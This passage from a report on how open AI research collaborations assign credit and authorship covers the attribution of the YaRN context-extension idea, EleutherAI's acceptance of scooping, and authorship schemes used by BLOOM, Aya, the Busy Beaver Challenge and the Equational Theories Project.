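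But the code team could also have seen the post, which had been public for about two months. Their colleagues at Meta had cited a thread from the same Reddit forum. The published evidence fits either explanation.

bloc97 posted the idea first, whether Code Llama's developers copied it or found it themselves. The developers could have cited the post to let readers know this without implying that they had copied it. Chen and colleagues cited kaiokendev in this way.

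### One person under several names

The first version of the YaRN paper listed Reddit, GitHub and X usernames beneath the authors' names, so a reader who knew bloc97 from Reddit could see that this was Peng. A later version omits those usernames but still cites "bloc97" and "emozilla" for the earlier posts. A reader who misses the hint in the authors' email addresses might think Peng and Quesnelle were building on other people's work.

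Other researchers have credited the work in several ways:

- *PoSE* (2023), a paper on a cheaper way to train for long contexts, cites the change of base under the names Peng and Quesnelle.
- *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) cites kaiokendev and bloc97 by username. But it presents bloc97's 2023 post as building on a paper that it dates to 2024.
- *NLP • LLM Context Length Extension*, a set of online notes, credits emozilla with kaiokendev's original idea.
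- *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) credits emozilla's adjustable method to the YaRN paper instead of the Reddit post.

The last of these does little harm, because emozilla co-wrote YaRN. Someone who never writes a paper could lose all credit through the same habit. A count of citations by real name would also miss those to "bloc97".

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists both YaRN and a changed base among the methods behind the long context windows of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Peng and Quesnelle benefited from having their names on such a widely used method. Quesnelle, now chief technology officer of Nous Research, an AI company he co-founded, includes the YaRN paper among his publications. kaiokendev is cited too, but under a name that an employer might not be able to connect to a person.

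### Did any of this happen on Discord?

EleutherAI's account of the research traces the main steps to Reddit and GitHub and doesn't mention Discord, though the hobbyists' usernames might suggest they did the work there. In the Hugging Face thread, Discord is mentioned only because emozilla used the same name there as on Twitter, and kaiokendev chose email.

The authors may still have discussed the work privately on Discord, since Fan listed EleutherAI as one of his affiliations and EleutherAI does most of its work there. But no public evidence shows that any of the main ideas started on Discord, so this case is better evidence for what public forums can do than for what chat can.

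The choice of website affected the credit. *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, gives the URLs for bloc97's Reddit post and pull request. Readers can open both and see the username, which most couldn't have done with a link to a Discord message.

The Reddit posts also helped the authors find each other. emozilla developed a variation in response to bloc97's post, and bloc97 then contributed to emozilla's repository. If both had kept their ideas private until they had a paper, they might have become competitors instead of co-authors.

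### A notebook and a two-word trick

People were running and adapting the VQGAN-CLIP image notebook long before there was a paper to cite. When the paper came out in 2022, EleutherAI joked that writing it up had taken about a year.

The VQGAN-CLIP paper lists seven authors, including Katherine Crowson and Stella Biderman. In the year before it appeared, anyone who wanted to credit the method could only cite a notebook, and notebooks are easy to copy and change. Someone who received a fifth-hand copy might have known who made the latest change but not who wrote the original.

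The "unreal engine" trick is a much smaller idea, but its origin is easier to trace. EleutherAI's first retrospective reproduces the message in which jbuster guessed that the words would improve a picture. It also includes the resulting image, "the angel of the sea", and identifies it as the first made with the trick.

Without the blog post, outsiders would probably have known the trick but not who found it. The retrospective is good evidence of what jbuster wrote, but weaker evidence that nobody had tried the words earlier. Members could check their own server, but not every other place where people were experimenting with image models.

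jbuster's message is the kind that usually disappears from the record. In the invented example, a short quotation in a blog post would have been enough to preserve Jonas's part in the work, even if he hadn't done enough to be an author.

### Why EleutherAI accepted the risk of scooping

Scooping happens when someone else publishes an idea or result first. Phang and colleagues worried most about people publishing findings from EleutherAI's server without crediting its members. AI research moves quickly, and a company or well-funded university can run a large experiment while volunteers are still looking for processors.

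They gave no example of a stolen idea and no estimate of how often theft happened, so their warning is hard to judge. But naming a case would have meant publicly accusing someone, perhaps without being able to prove it.

It is hard to prove that an idea came from a post in an open channel, because anyone can read the channel without leaving a trace. If a stranger publishes an idea two months after a member posts it, the stranger may have copied it, forgotten where they read it, or never visited the server. The dates show who posted first, but not which of these explanations is correct.

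Shared details are better evidence of copying than a shared idea. Many people might try a larger base, but if a paper used bloc97's exact exponent, D/(D−2), without deriving it, that would suggest its authors had seen the formula. Repeating a mistake from the message would be even more suspicious. Researchers accused of copying could defend themselves with code or notes that predate the message.

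EleutherAI's members tried to protect their credit by publishing blog posts and tweets that people could cite. Phang and colleagues give the example of a 2021 tweet by Biderman about whether rotary encoding was really as good as EleutherAI's members kept saying. The tweet shows that the group was discussing the method publicly by then, but Su's paper remains the right citation for the invention.

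Members who tweet or blog about an idea get credit only if other researchers find the tweet or post and choose to cite it. Writing it also takes time, and a member who doesn't yet realise that an idea is valuable has no reason to blog about it.

Phang and colleagues still called scooping an "acceptable sacrifice" for the benefits of working in public. This is reasonable for EleutherAI as a group, because it wanted more people to study language models, and a useful idea can help the field even when someone else publishes it. The group also had other projects and a growing reputation.

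Individual members may have more to lose. Biderman could miss out on credit for one result and still have a long list of papers, but a student like Wen might have only one result and need it to get a job.

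## Which rules for authorship have open collaborations tried?

For a student like Wen, getting credit usually means being listed as an author of a paper. In a university laboratory, a few people who know each other decide who is listed. The leaders of an open project may have to choose among hundreds of volunteers, some of whom they know only by a username.

### What journals expect of an author

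Many journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules have spread well beyond medicine. Under these rules, an author must do all of the following:

- contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data
- help draft the paper or revise its content critically
- approve the final version
- agree to answer for the whole work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any doubts about its accuracy.

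Anyone who meets only some of these conditions belongs in the acknowledgements. The committee adds that people who did enough of the research should get the chance to help with the paper, so a leader can't disqualify a volunteer by never sending the draft.

In the invented example, Wen ran the test that confirmed the repeated pages were the cause, so she would qualify if she also read and corrected the draft. Jonas had suggested that explanation, which arguably counts as interpreting the data. But he never came back to the thread, so he couldn't revise, approve or answer for a paper.

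The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) is a list of 14 roles, such as "conceptualization", "software" and "data curation". Journals that use it ask which roles each person filled. CRediT doesn't determine who should be an author, but it includes several jobs that ICMJE's rules leave out.

| Work in a research server | Enough research to count under ICMJE's rules? | Closest CRediT role |
|---|---|---|
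| Giving a decisive hint | Arguably | Conceptualization |
| Finding a bug | Only if it substantially changed the work | Software or validation |
| Cleaning data | Usually | Data curation |
| Lending processors | No | Resources |
| Moderating the channels | No | Project administration, at a stretch |

A role can still hide large differences. "Software" could mean correcting one line or writing the whole training program.

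### The Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B

Cleaning data was most of the work on the Pile, and the people who did it became authors. An appendix lists the datasets and analyses each of them worked on. Gao and colleagues thanked three other people for reviewing the manuscript.

*The Pile* listed 12 authors, all with EleutherAI as their only affiliation, so no university or employer shared the credit. Its successor, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), listed 27 authors and 14 affiliations, with nine authors naming EleutherAI.

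The GPT-NeoX-20B paper has 17 authors. The three leads, Sid Black, Stella Biderman and Eric Hallahan, come first, and the others follow in alphabetical order. Alphabetical order gives readers no information about who did more, according to *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (2012). On a short list, readers may not know whether the order is deliberate, since three authors ranked by contribution will still come out alphabetically about one time in six. Black and colleagues avoided both problems by explaining the order in a footnote and describing each person's work in an appendix.

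They were stricter about granting authorship for work on software. They tested the model with EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs standard tests on language models. They thanked seven people for their work on the program but didn't make them authors of the paper.

The people who supplied the processors, including four members of CoreWeave's staff, were also thanked but not listed as authors. BLOOM's team gave more credit for similar work. They thanked Rémi Lacroix, of the French centre that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer, and also listed him as an author under "Engineering". Lacroix may have done more hands-on work than CoreWeave's staff, but the two projects may also have defined authorship differently.

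### BLOOM's ten categories

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and hundreds of them contributed directly to something it released. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists its authors under ten categories, such as "Dataset", "Tokenization" and "Broader Impacts". The names fill more than two pages. Many people appear several times, and Biderman appears in seven categories.

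The top category, "Major Contributors", has 35 names. It was for people without whom BLOOM would not have happened, or who had spent more than 20% of their time on BigScience. One day in a five-day week is reasonable to ask of someone whose employer supports the project, but a lot to ask of a volunteer with another job. Volunteers could still qualify by being indispensable, but somebody had to judge whether they were.

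The organisers tried to keep readers from treating the list as a ranking. They put the major contributors in random order, apart from Teven Le Scao, who comes first. In the other categories they sorted people by first name, but deliberately put Thomas Wolf last under "Organization".

Some of the categories are broad. "Tokenization" lists 18 people, including those who built BLOOM's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and those who wrote a separate paper on the subject. Someone with a question about the tokenizer can narrow the search from hundreds of people to 18, but can't tell from the category which of them built it. "Applications" includes members of working groups on medical and historical texts, whose work wasn't part of training the model.

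### Authorship by points

*Aya Dataset* (2024) has 33 authors, but 2,997 people registered to write and correct its examples. Volunteers worked for an average of only five days during the year-long project. The organisers recognised people's work on a public leaderboard as the project ran.

A new example earned two points. A correction could earn three: one for rating the example, one for editing the question and one for editing the answer. The higher possible score for corrections doesn't seem to have put people off writing new examples, as the finished dataset has 138,844 of them and 65,270 corrected ones.

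Points rewarded quantity more reliably than quality. One person made 3,684 contributions in three languages but misunderstood the format, pasting part of a text as the question and the rest as the answer. Halfway through the project, the organisers added a quality score based on ratings from other volunteers in the same language. People then submitted more examples and wrote longer answers. The score may have encouraged them, but the organisers were also asking for longer answers, and there was no comparison group without the score. The score couldn't help much in Sindhi, which had only one active volunteer.

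The project behind *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025), which collected images from Southeast Asia for training AI models, required 200 points for authorship and ordered the authors by their totals. Anyone could collect or check images, but the organisers reserved experiments, writing and management for themselves and selected collaborators.

Volunteers can easily understand this rule before they start work, and the organisers explained it at every public meeting. Three earlier dataset projects had used similar thresholds. But a volunteer with 199 points misses out on authorship despite doing practically the same work as one with 200. The rule also differs from ICMJE's, because someone could earn enough points by collecting images without helping to write or revise the paper.

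### Authors known only by a handle

The Busy Beaver Challenge was an open mathematics project run mainly on Discord. Its members studied Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some of these machines run forever. The members wanted to find the largest number of steps that a machine with five states, or sets of rules, can take on a blank tape before stopping.

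The answer is 47,176,870. To prove it, volunteers had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. They wrote programs that could settle large groups of machines at once, and proved 13 difficult cases individually.

About 400 people had posted some 135,000 messages on the server by the time Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, described the work. They used three levels of credit:

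- People whose contributions were key to the result became authors. There are 19 of them, in alphabetical order.
- Many others are in the acknowledgements.
- Everyone who took part in the discussions belongs to "The bbchallenge Collaboration", which is itself listed as an author.

The collective name gives some credit to people like Jonas, who made a useful remark and then stopped participating. That credit won't help them much in a job application, since they share it with hundreds of others.

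Three of the authors, Iijil, mxdys and savask, appear only under their handles. Georgi Georgiev appears with his handle, Skelet, in brackets. He had published a program for the problem in 2003, 19 years before the project began. The group used an improved version of one of that program's methods to settle more than 99% of the machines that don't get stuck in loops. The YaRN paper drew on a blog post by kaiokendev in a similar way, but cited the post instead of listing kaiokendev as an author.

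Anonymous authorship seems to conflict with ICMJE's requirement that authors answer for their work. The conflict mattered less here because mxdys finished the proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step. Readers who trust Coq don't have to trust mxdys, because they need only check a 121-line file containing the main claim and its definitions. Even before the Coq proof, the group required each program's author to supply a written proof that it worked, and someone else to reproduce the program independently.

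Most AI research has no equivalent of Coq, which checks proofs automatically. An anonymous researcher can publish code and training logs for others to check, but repeating a large training run may cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

The same issue comes up with AI systems. ICMJE doesn't accept chatbots as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy. This objection is weaker in formal mathematics, where a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. But authorship also gives people credit that helps their careers, and an AI system doesn't need that credit. Blanchard and colleagues described their use of AI in an appendix.

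### Giving every author a list of roles

Shortly after the Busy Beaver result, the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project. It took 4,694 simple equations, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, where ∘ is any way of combining two things. For every pair, the volunteers had to decide whether the first equation implies the second:

4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions

More than 50 people contributed. They talked on Zulip, collaborated on GitHub, checked their proofs with Lean, and finished in a few months.

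*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) has a companion document that describes each author's contributions under CRediT's headings. CRediT's roles are the same from paper to paper, so an employer who has never heard of the project can understand them. BLOOM's categories are more informative about the model but would make little sense for a project in algebra.

The authors' details show that they came from inside and outside universities. Nicholas Carlini and Aaron Hill, for instance, are listed as "Unaffiliated".

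The companion document doesn't determine how other people cite the paper. *Rózsa* (2026), a later paper on computer-checked reasoning about equations, cites it as "M. Bolan et al." This is normal practice, but Bolan comes first because of the alphabet, and the short form omits everyone else, including Tao. If "The bbchallenge Collaboration" came first in an author list, a shortened citation would credit the group rather than whoever has the earliest surname.

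### Credit without a paper

Some contributors never appear on a paper but leave other public records.

| Record | What it rewards | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history | Adding or changing files | Suggestions, reviews and moderation |
| Citable software release | Work on that version of the program | People who join later |
| Leaderboard | Anything that earns points | Useful work that has no score |
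| List of records | Beating the previous best | Showing that nobody can beat it |

Using the commit history to assign authorship takes the least effort because version control records names automatically. But it credits whoever added the text, who may not be the person who had the idea. The Coq proof released by mxdys includes two years of work by the wider group, much of it worked out on Discord. Judging contributions by lines of code would give mxdys too much of the credit. The repository also belongs to the account ccz181078, so readers need the paper to connect it with mxdys.

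Citable releases solve part of this problem. A group can give a version of its program a list of authors and a DOI, a permanent identifier that other papers can cite. The seven people whom Black and colleagues only thanked are all listed as authors on the evaluation program's release, which the paper cites. The release also lists Niklas Muennighoff, who isn't in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper's author list or acknowledgements. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX training software lists 16 authors, seven of whom aren't authors on the model's paper.

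Author lists can contain mistakes that make people hard to find. Phang and colleagues list "P. Wang" as a coauthor in their reference for the GPT-Neo software, but "W. Phil" in their reference for the GPT-NeoX software. Both are apparently Phil Wang, but a program that counts citations by name would probably treat them as two people.

Credit can also disappear when somebody reuses the work. *The Sixth Generation of the Perseus Digital Library* (2024) describes a collection of sentences whose grammar people had marked up by hand. When another project converted the collection to a new format, it unintentionally dropped the annotators' names because the format had no place for them. The format's developers could have prevented this by storing each annotator's name with the sentence. AI datasets face the same risk because researchers often filter, merge and convert them.

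The Busy Beaver problem shows that rewarding records can overlook important work. Uwe Schult won a competition in Dortmund in 1983 with a five-state machine that stopped after 134,467 steps. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A list of record-holders would show no progress for the next 35 years, even though others were working to prove that no five-state machine could do better. The Busy Beaver Challenge gave its volunteers another way to measure progress by publishing the number of machines they still had to settle.

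GPU MODE's rankings have a similar weakness. They credit the person with the fastest program, but not someone who explains a clever technique to the whole server.

### Generous lists or strict ones?

Volunteers often receive little besides authorship for their work. Hughes and colleagues estimated that BigCode's volunteers gave the project at least as much time as its companies' employees, whose work was equivalent to six full-time jobs. Contributors named on the research paper received a BigCode T-shirt. A project gives up almost nothing by adding another author. Phang and colleagues thought that finding ways to reward good work was crucial to EleutherAI's future.

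A generous author list makes each name less informative to employers, because the person could have done a year's work or an afternoon's. It also divides responsibility among so many people that nobody may feel obliged to answer a difficult question about the results. No single BLOOM author, for example, could realistically vouch for all of the data, code, legal research and medical applications.

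A strict author list makes responsibility clearer but can leave out people whose work was essential. It also gives leaders more power over volunteers, since leaders usually decide who did enough to be listed.

For open projects, a generous author list with specific roles seems the better choice. The roles should be precise enough to show, for example, that one person trained the model and another corrected 50 examples. The list should also name a few people who agree to answer for the whole paper. Leaders should publish the authorship rule before work begins so that volunteers can decide whether the project is worth their time.

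Even with a good rule, people may disagree about the order of names. *Authorship ethics* (2021) reviews several surveys of researchers. In one, 94% opposed alphabetical order, and 74% thought the most significant contributors were the first, second and corresponding authors. In another, 32% would have given first place to the person who needed it most for their career, such as a student, and 6% would have given it to the most senior person.

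Putting Wen first because she needs a job would be kind, but it would mislead an employer who assumed she had done the most work. A statement of roles would reduce this problem if the employer read it.

### Does open work lead to jobs?

Some contributors have benefited. Leo Gao and Ben Wang, who co-wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, later worked at OpenAI. Muennighoff helped write EleutherAI's evaluation program in 2021 and was a major contributor to BLOOM a year later. By 2025, two of the YaRN paper's authors, Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole, were listing the AI companies poolside and Teraflop AI as affiliations.

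Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research in which open-source developers named career development among their motives. BigScience's contributors also wanted to learn skills and publish research. These studies explain why people volunteered but not how many got what they wanted.

The success stories are also weak evidence that authorship itself leads to jobs. Gao and Wang led difficult projects, so employers might have hired them for their skills even if their names had appeared only in a code repository. People who contributed for months and never found research work are much harder to trace, particularly if they used a handle.

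A points threshold offers a way to test whether authorship helps volunteers' careers. Volunteers with 195 and 205 points have done nearly the same amount of work, but under a 200-point rule only those with 205 become authors. Researchers could follow both groups for a few years and compare their jobs and later papers. They would need to allow for ambitious volunteers who noticed they were close to 200 points and worked a little longer to get there.
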